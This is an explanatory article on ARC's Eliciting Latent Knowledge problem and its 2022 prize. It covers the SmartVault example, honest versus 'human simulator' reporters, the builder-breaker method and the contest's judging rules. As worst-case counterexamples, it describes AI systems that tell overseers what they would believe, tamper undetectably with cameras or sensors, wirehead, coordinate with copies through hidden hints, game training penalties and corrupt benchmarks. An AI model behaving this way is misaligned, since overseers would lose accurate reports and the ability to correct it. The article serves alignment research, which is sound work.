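# Judging AI alignment proposals by counterexample: the Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize

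## What was the ELK problem, and why was there no answer key?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to answer questions truthfully even when the people overseeing it cannot check the answers. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem in December 2021 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research non-profit. ARC offered prizes for proposed solutions in January and February 2022 and judged the entries itself (Alignment Research Center, *ELK prize results*).

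### A diamond, a camera and a predictor

The report's running example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and a vast array of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for its owners to operate well, so they train an AI system to do it. The core of that system is the predictor, a model that takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate samples of this predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. An algorithm then searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage would rate highly.

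Nobody in this loop has to understand the actions, so the system can beat thieves that its owners could not, but it can also be rewarded for failing to protect the diamond. Some action sequences leave the diamond on its pedestal. Others leave a convincing fake there, or a camera that shows a diamond whatever is in the room. If the footage looks the same, the rating is the same, so the search doesn't favor the plans that protect the diamond. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a simple example in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens. The evaluators see a diamond and reward the result, so training pushes the system towards letting it happen again.

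The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because a capable enough system might find plans that defeat the new cameras too, which would leave the owners in an arms race with their own security system.

They start instead with a predictor that correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after someone has hacked it. The footage no longer depends on what is in the room, so something in the predictor's internal calculations has to track the hack for the forecast to be right. In that informal sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, even though it outputs only video. If the evaluators could ask it whether the video shows what is really in the room, a "no" would be enough for them to reject the plan, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked.

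### Two reporters that fit the same data

The report adds a second output section (a "head" in machine learning), called the reporter, to the predictor's network. The reporter takes a question in plain language and computes an answer from the predictor's internal state.

A reporter is easy to build but hard to train to be honest. People can supply correct answers only for episodes they understand. So the obvious approach is to let a weak AI run the vault, one clumsy enough that people can see any theft or tampering on film, and to train the reporter to match their answers about those episodes. The hope is that a reporter trained to answer honestly about easy episodes will also answer honestly about hard ones.

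That might well work. Christiano and colleagues call it plausible on its face. But at least two very different reporters would come through this training with perfect marks:

- The **direct translator** finds what the predictor represents as true and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person looking at them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

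Suppose a thief has taken the diamond, and someone asks each reporter whether it is still in the room.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| People watching can tell it is gone (every theft in the training data) | "No" | "No" |
| Tampering fools the people watching (never in the training data) | "No" | "Yes" |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels people gave. If the labels are perfect, these two reporters have exactly the same loss, so the data doesn't determine which one training will produce. But if something fools the evaluators into mislabelling even one episode, the human simulator reproduces their mistake and has the lower loss.

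The same problem arises without a vault, and Alexander's essay begins with language models. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, a weak model answers that the mirror is broken. A more advanced one answers seven years of bad luck, because that is how such text tends to continue. A developer can reward true answers and penalise false ones. But as long as the grader makes no mistakes, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the grader believes" both fit the graded examples.

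One natural fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the audience. A person could operate the vault, fool the people watching, and then label the episode truthfully. A reporter that imitated the audience would now get some training examples wrong. Christiano and colleagues accept that this rules out the crudest human simulator, but a reporter could still match the operator's labels by simulating an extremely thorough person who checks for every trick a human could have thought of. It would go wrong only on tricks outside human knowledge, such as an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through some property of transistors that no human understands. No operator could stage such a trick on purpose, so no label would expose the error.

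### Ontology mismatch

How far human understanding falls short depends on how the predictor represents the world. If the predictor had a single internal variable meaning "the diamond is in the room", the reporter's job would be trivial. In this literature, an ontology is the set of basic concepts that a person or a model uses to describe things. An ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's concepts don't correspond to human ones, so somebody has to find a translation between them. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, calls learning this translation the core difficulty.

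To have a definite case to argue about, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. The human's net might have one variable for the location of the diamond, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The translation is easy to describe in this case, since it requires finding the diamond among the points and checking which of the human's values covers that spot. Nobody expects a real AI system to be one big Bayes net, but a real system could plausibly reason this way some of the time, and it would be odd if an honest reporter worked for more complicated real predictors and failed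 on this simple one.

The report also works through a case in which the right translation is known exactly. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. Suppose the predictor tracks individual cells, while the people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain what they see by positing objects, including one kind that moves diagonally and another that flickers between sizes six and eight. Each object is a precise pattern of cells, so the cells determine whether one is at a given place. But the direct translator has to contain these patterns to recognize the objects, so it grows as the patterns get larger. The human simulator, which is the dishonest reporter, needs only the people's rules of thumb. These grow more slowly, so it is simpler to learn when the patterns are large enough.

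Christiano and colleagues use atoms and cells as convenient examples, but they worry more about a messy mismatch, where the predictor's internal structure is neither a finer nor a coarser version of the human picture and a person might not recognise it as consisting of concepts at all. They don't claim to know that this will happen. Large models might mostly use concepts like ours, they say, and researchers would then just need to find them.

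### The competitiveness condition

ARC required solutions to be competitive, which ruled out avoiding the mismatch by building a predictor that uses only human concepts. Christiano and colleagues compare the modified system with the one developers would have built without worrying about honesty. The modified system must take a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and predict about as well when nobody is asking it questions.

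This leaves room for a more expensive reporter. If training the reporter costs a tenth as much as training the predictor, then doubling the reporter's cost raises the total by about 9%. Retraining the predictor under a restriction to human concepts is another matter. The restriction might cost it a large share of its predictive power, and a rival who skipped it would have the stronger system. The condition is really about incentives: if honesty is expensive, somebody will do without it. (Anyone who thinks that developers could agree to accept weaker predictors has less reason to insist on it.)

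Competitiveness also limits how much AI assistants can help. Given unlimited time and computing power, assistants might teach people everything the predictor has learned, and the people could then label the hard cases themselves. But explaining may take more time and computing power than predicting. By analogy, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a more powerful version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. The contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, therefore asked entrants to assume that people could eventually understand the missing facts, but not within the available budget.

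### Why nobody could score an entry

An entry to the contest was a written description of a training strategy for predictors that understood things their overseers did not. The models of the time were too weak for the problem to fully arise, which Christiano and colleagues gave as one of their reasons for working on paper. An entrant could have tested a strategy on a small model, but if people can understand everything the model might do, the test covers only the top row of the table, where both reporters give the same answers.

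An ordinary test set fails for the same reason. A benchmark compares a model's answers with known correct ones, but here the known answers covered only questions that people could settle, and a human simulator would answer all of those correctly. The questions that would expose it are the ones where people are fooled, and nobody had labels for those. A toy world like the Game of Life has an answer key, since whoever writes the simulation can read off the truth, but success there wouldn't show whether the strategy carried over to a predictor trained on the real world.

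A mathematical proof couldn't replace a test, because nobody had a formal definition of what it means for a model to know something. Christiano and colleagues list some signs that a model knows the answer to a question. For example, the question should concern something concrete with observable effects, and some feature of the model's computation should reliably track that thing and thereby improve the model's predictions. They say these signs aren't a definition, and they don't really expect one before someone solves the problem. Until then, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment." For the contest, this meant the judgment of very few people. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post encouraging people to enter, ARC then consisted of Christiano and Xu.

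Judges also had no known solution to compare proposals against. The Alignment Research Center described ELK as unsolved in the worst case. For every strategy it had thought of, it could describe a situation in which the trained model would give plainly wrong answers to simple questions, even though it had the information to answer them correctly. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution was possible at perhaps 50%.

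People could still recognise a failure. If the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because a fake will be sitting on the pedestal, and the reporter answers that the real diamond is there, then the reporter is wrong under any sensible definition of knowledge. ARC restricted the problem to clear cases like this, such as quickly swapping the diamond for a fake. A strategy didn't have to handle unclear ones, such as replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time with fresh carbon over many years. This restriction let critics judge a strategy by looking for a counterexample, and ARC tied its prizes to the counterexamples it had already published.

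## How does the builder-breaker game test a proposal, and why was it used instead of proof?

ARC looks for counterexamples by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a situation in which that training goes wrong. One person can play both roles. In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano explains that he does much of his research this way, alternating between inventing an algorithm and inventing a story in which it fails. He and his colleagues use a version of this method specialised to ELK.

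### How a round works

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which describes how the predictor works inside and how the people who label the data think.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue back, either by asking for more detail and finding a contradiction in the breaker's scenario, or by showing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

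If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for a new test case; otherwise, the builder looks for a new strategy. Test cases and strategies usually start out vague. A builder might say only "label just the episodes people are confident about", which could mean many different algorithms, and the breaker first tries to defeat all of them at once. If that is too hard, the builder fills in details to give the breaker a clearer target.

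The game is scored this way because ARC wants a strategy that works in the worst case. A strategy solves ELK if training with it gives an honest reporter in every situation that nobody can rule out, so a single situation where it might not is enough to reject the strategy, however many others it handles. Surviving a round proves much less, because the builder has dealt with only one of these situations.

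Christiano and colleagues hope the game will end in one of two ways. The players may find a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for testing in practice. Or they may find a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes ELK itself look impossible. Christiano counts the second ending as a kind of victory too, because it would show what makes alignment hard.

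### Round one: the baseline

The baseline strategy is to train the reporter on episodes that people understand. The breaker's test case is the pair of Bayes nets. The bad reporter is the human simulator, which fits the data as well as the direct translator does.

The breaker has not shown that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two would be found by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network to lower its loss. But the builder claims that the strategy works in every situation, so an open question counts against the builder. To continue, the builder must either argue that training would avoid the human simulator or change the strategy so that it would.

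### Round two: penalising complexity

One such change is a regularizer, a penalty that depends on the reporter's structure and not just on its answers. Training then minimises a sum:

total = loss on the questions + λ × penalty

Here λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty matters. With perfect labels the two reporters' losses are equal, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty.

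The builder's first idea is to penalise complex reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, including how all their concepts relate to each other. The direct translator only has to store where each human concept shows up inside the predictor. That seems like less to store, so the penalty should favour honesty.

The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The human simulator doesn't need to grow, because its size depends only on the people it imitates. But the direct translator may have to, because it has to find the same human concepts in a larger and less familiar net.

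As an example with invented numbers, suppose the human simulator takes 1,000 bits to write down and the direct translator takes two bits for each variable in the predictor's net.

| Variables in the predictor's net | Direct translator | Human simulator | Reporter with the lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 300 bits | 1,000 bits | Direct translator |
| 500 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | Neither |
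| 5,000 | 10,000 bits | 1,000 bits | Human simulator |

In the bottom row, both reporters have a loss of zero. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1,000 for the direct translator and 100 for the human simulator, so training selects the wrong reporter. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because the direct translator's penalty is ten times as large at any positive value.

In the top row the penalty succeeds. The honest reporter, the direct translator, has a total of 30, while the dishonest one, the human simulator, still has 100. Mistakes in the labels could add up to 70 to the honest reporter's total before the dishonest one became the better choice. Christiano and colleagues expect a margin like this whenever a strategy really favours honesty, which is one reason they concentrate on the case where the labels are perfect.

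The builder can try to stay in the top row by using a separate reporter for each narrow topic, such as which places contain diamonds, instead of one reporter for all questions. The direct translator would then have to locate only a few concepts, while the human simulator would still need most of its model of the world to answer anything well. If this cut the direct translator from 10,000 bits to 500, the penalty would work again. But the breaker can make the predictor ten times bigger, and on the same assumptions the narrow translator would then need 5,000 bits.

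To show how translation might get harder in this way, Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that models the world in terms of low-level physics and a reporter that has to report how many people are in the room. Each extra layer between the two (rigid bodies, molecules, atoms, fields) makes the translation longer. They concede that the example isn't very realistic and that the growth can't go on forever, since the physical world has only finite complexity. The Game of Life case is simpler, because there the growth follows from the size of the cell patterns. To win the round, the builder would have to show that translation always stays simpler than simulation, for example because every human concept has a short definition in terms of any good predictor, but nobody had an argument for this.

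### Round three: penalising computation time

The builder might penalise slow reporters instead of complicated ones. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to infer what probably happened from what the camera shows, and it has to do this across the human's whole net. The direct translator only looks up the answer in the predictor.

At first this seems to fail for the same reason. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor whose net has ten trillion variables, where answering almost any question means looking at many of them. To invent some more numbers, a direct translator that has to read one variable in every thousand takes ten billion steps, ten thousand times as many as a human simulator that takes a million.

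But the builder has a better reply this time. The predictor has already done a great deal of inference to forecast the video, and the direct translator can reuse the results, while the human simulator has to redo the work in human terms. If the simulator tries to do this as well as it can, it may need more than a million steps, and the direct translator's advantage might even grow as the predictor grows.

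So the breaker has to specify in the test case that inference in the human's net is fairly easy. The builder can object that it can't be easy in general. For instance, if the camera shows an encrypted message, working out the original text could take a prohibitive amount of computation. The breaker answers that the human simulator only has to do as well as the direct translator on the training questions, and both might fail to decrypt the message.

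The builder could still win by finding training questions that are hard for the human simulator but easy for the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues didn't have such questions but couldn't rule them out, so they called this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones and left it for further research. They would also settle for less than perfect honesty. If translating were only a useful shortcut, the best reporter would still contain a direct translator somewhere inside it, and they think getting this far might solve the hardest part of the problem.

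The breaker therefore won round three with a case that its own writers thought might be flawed. The game allowed this because a counterexample does not have to be certain.

### What makes a counterexample admissible

A counterexample must be concrete about how the predictor reasons and how people answer questions, but it can leave out irrelevant details such as who is president. The final answer has to be clearly wrong, and the model has to understand the question and know that the answer is wrong. The breaker can show that the model understands the question by supposing, for example, that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.

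The situation also has to be possible, meaning that nobody can find a contradiction in it or a conflict with something known about the world, but it doesn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues write that if a predictor were one large Bayes net, "our training strategy is not allowed to fail."

The breaker also doesn't have to prove that the situation is possible. One counterexample is that explaining may take more work than predicting, and Christiano and colleagues claim only that this looks plausible on the surface. They say that a builder could defeat it by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn, but the counterexample stands until somebody makes that argument. In the comments on *My research methodology*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story of failure is compelling enough to act on.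 Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", and called this a pretty low bar.

Some counterexamples don't count. For example, the breaker might describe a reporter that answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". This reporter would fit data from any other year, but Christiano and colleagues don't consider such cases because they expect realistic regularization to get rid of them. Christiano also rejects stories in which the model is too weak to understand what people want, since the aim is to align capable models.

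He gives an example of a story against imitative generalization that turned out to be impossible. Imitative generalization is a proposal to search for models of the world that people can understand and that also predict the data well. In the story, an AI predicts everything by simulating the world at the level of atoms and reads the data off the simulated computer that stores it. Extra facts about how atoms relate to diamonds or people would then make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. The builder found a contradiction that ruled out this version of the story, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself.

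A revised version of the counterexample raises the same difficulty. The AI could reason roughly about some parts of the world and still use a model that is lower-level than the human one, or just alien and simpler. Christiano thought this version could probably happen, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

Adding detail is the normal way to check a story. Christiano begins another story with the bare claim that an AI hacks its cameras to make the future look good. He then supposes that the AI's task is to design a computing cluster. It changes some configuration files in ways that open security holes nobody understands, sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, and ends up corrupting the benchmarks people use to measure the cluster. If the story were incoherent, the added detail would probably expose it. Nobody can specify a whole world, so when to stop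 adding detail is a matter of judgment. Christiano and colleagues compare a vague counterexample to a proof that a mathematician leaves informal in the expectation that somebody could formalise it if necessary. If they tried to make a counterexample precise and couldn't, they would take it as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

This makes it easy to mistake a breaker's counterexample for a prediction. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), the alignment researcher Abram Demski gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI trained by reward takes control of the reward signal instead of doing its task. Someone who reads a lot of alignment research might conclude that researchers are confident this will happen. Demski says they are claiming only that reward signals can't rule it out. A safety plan that relied on AIs wireheading would be about as hopeless as one that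 relied on them not wireheading, because the breaker would ask what happens if AIs don't wirehead.

### "Get what you train for"

Breakers can reuse a very general move that the Alignment Research Center described in its contest announcement and called "get what you train for". If the builder proposes to train a model with some loss function, the breaker imagines a model that chooses its outputs to minimize that loss, then looks for a case where doing so differs from being honest. The human simulator is the plainest example, since the loss measures agreement with people's labels.

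The move also works on more sophisticated strategies. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising any reporter that works with many different predictors. A human simulator would be penalised because it reads only the actions and the video, so it would work with many predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, for example, it might check whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor's net are equal, which would produce gibberish with a predictor that used those variables for something else.

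The breaker imagines a reporter built to avoid that penalty. It checks a few details of the predictor it is attached to. If they match the details it was built to look for, it behaves like a human simulator; otherwise it outputs nonsense. This reporter gets the best possible score because it works with exactly one predictor, and the checks take very little time. The builder can object that the reporter has to memorise what the predictor looks like, and that a complexity penalty would catch this. The breaker then supposes that the predictor has a very short description, such as a few physical laws applied to an enormous number of atoms, so the reporter has almost nothing to memorise.

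According to the Alignment Research Center, a builder facing this move has two good replies. The builder can explain why training wouldn't realistically produce such a model, perhaps because a regularizer disfavours it, or show that the strategy works even if the model is deliberately looking for ways to lower its loss.

Demski sees the same pattern throughout attempts to teach AI systems by feedback. Whatever lesson people intend, their feedback also fits a model that has learned how the feedback process works and aims for good feedback. He describes Everitt and colleagues' partial fix for wireheading. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI gets feedback only on the situation it is in, so it never sees evidence against the idea that only the reward number matters. If people could also rate hypothetical situations, they could give a low rating to one in which the AI tampers with its reward.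 Demski's breaker replies that the AI might manipulate the raters from elsewhere.

### Why not a proof or an experiment?

A proof would be better than a game because it would cover every situation, including those nobody has thought of. But without a definition of what a model knows, there was nothing exact to prove. The game can work without that definition as long as the failures are obvious. Christiano and colleagues say their method fills a role like that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones.

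Christiano points to early cryptography as a precedent. Researchers there began by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. He also admits, in *My research methodology*, that the comparison with theoretical computer science is imperfect. When theorists say that an algorithm is slow on a certain kind of graph, they can write down the graph. Alignment researchers can't write down a whole world, so they have less firm ground for saying what counts as a hard case. Christiano thinks this is usually a difference of degree.

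He doesn't expect the game to end in a proof of safety either. At best, he hopes for some convincing arguments and years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible story of failure. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy that passes this test at 25–50%.

Christiano and colleagues argue against relying on experiments partly because they worry that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to develop another. They also say they can try out many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. Finding one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than fully describing how it behaves, and the failure can be in a toy example, since the algorithm is supposed to work there too. A commenter on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* similarly argues that assuming the worst is often far easier than reasoning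 about realistic cases, and that the only simpler assumption is that the problem never comes up.

Forecasting is the other difficulty. Most techniques for avoiding misbehaviour depend on what neural networks tend to learn, how they generalise, and how they change as they get bigger. People disagreed about all of this in 2021. A strategy that works in the worst case has to work whatever the answers are, so a builder and a breaker can make progress without agreeing on them. (The price is that they may reject something that would have worked perfectly well in practice.)

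Experiments are still necessary, and Christiano wanted theoretical and applied work to go on in parallel. A theoretical argument might show that an aligned system costs only a limited amount more than an ordinary one, but it matters a lot whether that means 1.01 or 101 times as much, and somebody has to measure it. He thought there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered. Even if theory did produce a good algorithm, he expected that getting it to run in practice would take orders of magnitude more work than the theory had.

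The game also differs from asking an expert for an opinion. A referee can reject a proposal because it seems unpromising, which gives its author nothing definite to answer. A breaker has to describe a specific situation and bad reporter, which other people can examine and the builder can dispute. There is still room for opinion, because somebody has to decide whether the situation is plausible, and Christiano calls the statement of the problem "incredibly imprecise".

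Demski thinks of the game as cooperative, because both players want a plan that works. Each is mainly responsible for avoiding one kind of mistake, and a good breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. He also thinks the game doesn't need the worst-case standard. A builder can argue that a plan will probably work, as long as they state their assumptions about which failures are improbable so the breaker can attack them. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) recommends alternating between building and breaking as a training exercise to learn which solutions are promising.

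Demski also suggests a way to tell whether a plan is improving before anyone knows if it works. Early plans are informal, and a breaker can often defeat one with a broad objection. If the breaker can raise only a narrow technical objection to an informal plan, Demski takes this as a good sign, because it suggests that the breaker finds the basic idea plausible and needs more detail to judge it.

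## What did an entry have to do to be paid?

To win a prize, an entry had to describe a training strategy that handled every counterexample the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published so far. ARC wrote that, in its builder-breaker game, "the breaker would need to specify something new about the test case" to make the strategy fail. The strategy didn't have to solve ELK, and an entry could still win even if ARC thought of a new counterexample within minutes of reading it.

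An entry could not win if an existing counterexample was enough to defeat it. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s announcement, someone posted a rough idea that ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered, and asked why it didn't qualify. The idea was to give the predictor a higher score when people who studied its network found it easy to understand, for instance because certain neurons clearly stood for diamonds or robbers. This was meant to prevent the ontology mismatch, but ARC had already explained why such a restriction could violate the competitiveness condition, so it didn't need a new counterexample to reject the idea.

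### Four standards for a proposal

There are at least four standards that judges could apply to a proposal like this.

| Standard | What the proposal needs | What happens if a judge finds a new counterexample in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Proved sound | A proof that covers every possible situation | This can't happen if the proof is right |
| No counterexample known after a long search | Years of failed attempts to break it | It fails |
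| Not broken in the time judges had | Judges who run out of time before they break it | It fails |
| Not broken by the published list | An answer to every counterexample on the list | It can still win |

To win a prize, an entry only had to survive the counterexamples on the published list. In its own research, ARC has the harder goal of finding a strategy for which it can't think of any counterexample, however long it looks.

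Under the published rule, an entry was supposed to lose if a known counterexample defeated it, even if a judge took weeks to notice that the counterexample applied. A quick break didn't disqualify an entry if the counterexample was new. Entrants could check their own work against the list of known counterexamples before submitting it. People often describe the prize as money for proposals that ARC couldn't quickly break, but under that rule the results would have depended on how clever and how busy the judges were, and entrants couldn't have checked their work this way.

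An entry could win the top prize even if ARC already knew how to break it. Some strategies ask several copies of a reporter related questions and penalise inconsistent answers. A commenter objected that a capable AI might realise what was going on and leave hints for its copies somewhere in the environment. ARC agreed that, in the worst case, this kind of counterexample applied to every proposal in its report. But it wasn't asking entrants to deal with it, and said it would "definitely" pay $50,000 for an entry if this was the only counterexample it could find.

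ARC left this family of counterexamples off the list because it wanted to work on other difficulties first, a choice it called a complicated aesthetic judgment. The low bar also suited the contest's purpose. ARC wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the contest as mostly a way for ARC to find researchers to hire.

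The rule didn't define "something new". When the Alignment Research Center announced the results, it said it had looked for a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world and had made many fuzzy judgment calls.

### Simplicity, speed and locality

The announcement summarised the existing counterexamples as nine features of a test case. These features describe the predictor's Bayes net and the human's net, which contains everything people could learn with AI assistants on the available budget. An entry had to work in a case with all nine features at once, so a builder couldn't answer one counterexample by assuming that the predictor was small and the next by assuming that it was large.

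Three features prevent a builder from relying on the honest reporter being simpler:

- The two nets can differ so much that the direct translator is very complex to specify.
- The human's net is simpler than the predictor's, by an arbitrarily large margin.
- The predictor's net has a short description, which is simpler than the human's net, again by an arbitrarily large margin.

The last two are compatible because a huge object can have a short description. For example, a multiplication table for every pair of numbers up to a billion would have a billion billion entries, but one sentence can explain how to produce it.

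Direct translation can also be slower than human simulation. The predictor's net is arbitrarily large, and each variable in the human's net depends on a constant fraction of the predictor's net, so direct translation can take arbitrarily long. The human simulator needs only easy inference, unless an entrant finds a way to generate questions that are hard for it.

A builder also can't make the reporter honest by training it to read only a few of the predictor's variables, because the diamond's location depends on a constant fraction of them.

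Another version of this hope uses the order in which the predictor computes things. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can report the theft once the predictor has computed that it happens. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people will believe. So the builder penalises reporters that read the later variables.

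The corresponding feature on the list is that a model can sometimes predict what people will believe before it has computed what is true. In an example ARC gave in the comments, whenever the diamond is in the room, a moment later either it is still there or something so confusing has happened that people aren't sure whether it is. People label only the episodes they are confident about. A reporter can therefore use the diamond's presence now to answer that it will be there a moment later, without computing whether this is true, and no label will contradict it.

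### Tampering that nobody can detect

The other three features are about tampering, and they match counterexamples to proposals that people had made before the contest opened. ARC awarded retroactive prizes to four such proposals, from David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000). It then added their counterexamples to the list so that nobody could win later with the same ideas. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains several of these counterexamples in detail.

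One idea was for the vault's owners to install a second set of cameras and microphones. They would never ask the predictor to forecast the readings from these sensors, and would show those readings only to the people answering the training questions. But a human simulator could predict those readings too, and then answer like a person who had seen all the readings. It wouldn't have to be certain which sensors existed, since it could predict readings for any that might exist.

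A more ambitious version trains a model to predict a sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then uses it to predict the readings of many sensors that nobody has installed. But all the training data comes from real sensors. If the model can infer that a sensor doesn't exist, it may treat the description as evidence that something is odd about the data, and its prediction may not resemble what the sensor would have shown.

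Some tampering might also escape every possible sensor. ARC imagines many tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes. If somebody broke an egg, the machines could imitate the sound of cracking and quickly make a yolk. Cases like this are the reason for the feature that the predictor correctly anticipates tampering while people see nothing suspicious.

People could instead investigate afterwards, for example by having an AI guide them in building an X-ray machine to check whether the room is empty. But the list also includes the possibility that no sequence of actions would reveal the tampering once it has happened. The AI might have disconnected the cameras and machinery from the world and connected them to a convincing simulation.

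Experiments can also give false alarms. An AI that has to show that something is wrong could tamper with a room where nothing was wrong and present the result as evidence. The builder might respond by counting only short experiments, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than creating new tampering.

ARC's counterexample is an AI that can spend 10*N* + 100 steps tampering in such a way that exposing it takes *N* steps. If it tampers for 200 steps, exposing it takes 10, and the theory works. But if it tampers for 3,100 steps, exposing it takes 300, and someone could have tampered with an untouched room in 200. The room with the most tampering would then look safer than a normal one. (ARC's own example stops at 1,100 steps, which doesn't quite get there on these figures.)

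The last hope was that secret tampering would resemble visible tampering. Someone who feeds a fake picture to a camera has to specify the picture, and people would notice if it were physically impossible. They could then learn to distrust any plan with similar steps. ARC's counterexample is an AI that first installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code chosen in advance. Changing even one action to make the tampering visible would trigger the device and prevent the tampering, so people would have no similar but visible plan to learn from. The matching feature on the list is undetectable tampering that has nothing recognisably in common with the detectable kind and whose early steps can't lead to detectable tampering.

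### Impossible, or just unlikely?

An entrant could also qualify by arguing that this combination of features can't occur, because some are impossible or because they are inconsistent with each other. The strategy then wouldn't have to work in that situation.

A commenter who had already received an award from ARC tried to do this with the tiny machines. The commenter argued that there are only finitely many ways of sensing things, so people could use AI to help cover most of them, and a tiny sensor somewhere would detect the machines before they were all active. If ARC thought that some damage would escape every small combination of futuristic sensors, the commenter wanted a specific example. The argument about sensors is the right kind, but the request for an example shifts the burden of proof from the builder to ARC.

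Since a counterexample didn't have to be likely, another commenter asked whether even an exponentially unlikely one would count. The commenter imagined a theorem showing that models of a certain kind were so unlikely to learn some bad behaviour that people could train them until the end of the universe without seeing it. ARC replied that it would be fine with a proposal that flips coins and fails with small probability, as long as that probability is small in every possible world.

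ARC's standard treats two kinds of improbability differently. Suppose there are a million ways the predictor might work, all equally likely. One strategy has some randomness that produces a bad reporter one time in a million, however the predictor works. Another always succeeds for 999,999 kinds of predictor and always fails for the remaining one. Both have the same overall chance of failure, but only the first is acceptable, because a breaker can describe a world in which the second is certain to fail. A theorem like the commenter's could therefore help if the chance came from the training process, though a breaker could still attack the theorem's assumptions about the model.

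### The moving bar

The list of counterexamples could grow during the contest. If ARC received several entries with a similar idea, it might describe the idea in the comments, credit the entrants, and give a counterexample. New entries then had to handle that counterexample too, so a strategy that qualified for a prize early in the contest might not qualify later.

The standard for winning a prize probably rose less than the rule allowed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged a first round of 30 proposals while the contest was still open. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC said it would release summaries and counterexamples only after the February 15 deadline, and asked people to keep their entries private until then. Later entrants therefore didn't have to answer the counterexamples to the first winners unless ARC had already published them elsewhere. More than a dozen of the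 eventual winning entries used versions of one basic strategy.

### Payment and conditions

An entry that cleared the bar earned $5,000. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered before that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break. A new idea is a stronger requirement than a new detail in the test case, which was all that a $5,000 entry had to require. Prizes in between were for promising ideas that ARC had already considered, and for proposals that came with new counterexamples, clarified the problem or were interesting in some other way. (In the end, no prize was larger than $20,000.)

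ARC awarded prizes at its own discretion and warned that the rules weren't fully precise. To reduce this uncertainty, it invited people to email a rough outline and promised to reply, if it had time, with an answer somewhere between "This qualifies" and "This definitely doesn't qualify". Someone who sent several proposals would get at least as much as the best one deserved, but perhaps not much more, so submitting many minor variations had little benefit.

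Entrants generally had to describe their strategy precisely enough that ARC could see how to implement it. A vague idea is hard to break, because its author can always say they meant a different version. As an exception, people who supplied their own new counterexample could describe a very broad approach and show why nothing of that kind could work. Entrants could also submit a broad idea together with one specific version of it. ARC advised anyone proposing a regularizer to have at least one concrete case with all the listed features where they could confirm that it preferred the direct translator.

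ARC held proposals to a higher standard if they changed only the training data or penalised only the reporter's behaviour. It suspected that a solution would have to "open up the black box" by including a loss term that depends on the model's internal structure. It thought the most plausible exception was a way to make the loss computationally hard to game, probably with help from the AI itself.

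One commenter imagined a hundred evaluators, ranging from one who is very easy to fool to the best that humans can manage. The reporter would see the weakest evaluator's label, which would be deliberately wrong about 10% of the time. It would gain 1 point for agreeing with a correct label, gain 10 for correcting a wrong one, and lose 1,000 for any false answer. The commenter hoped the reporter would learn never to deceive anyone.

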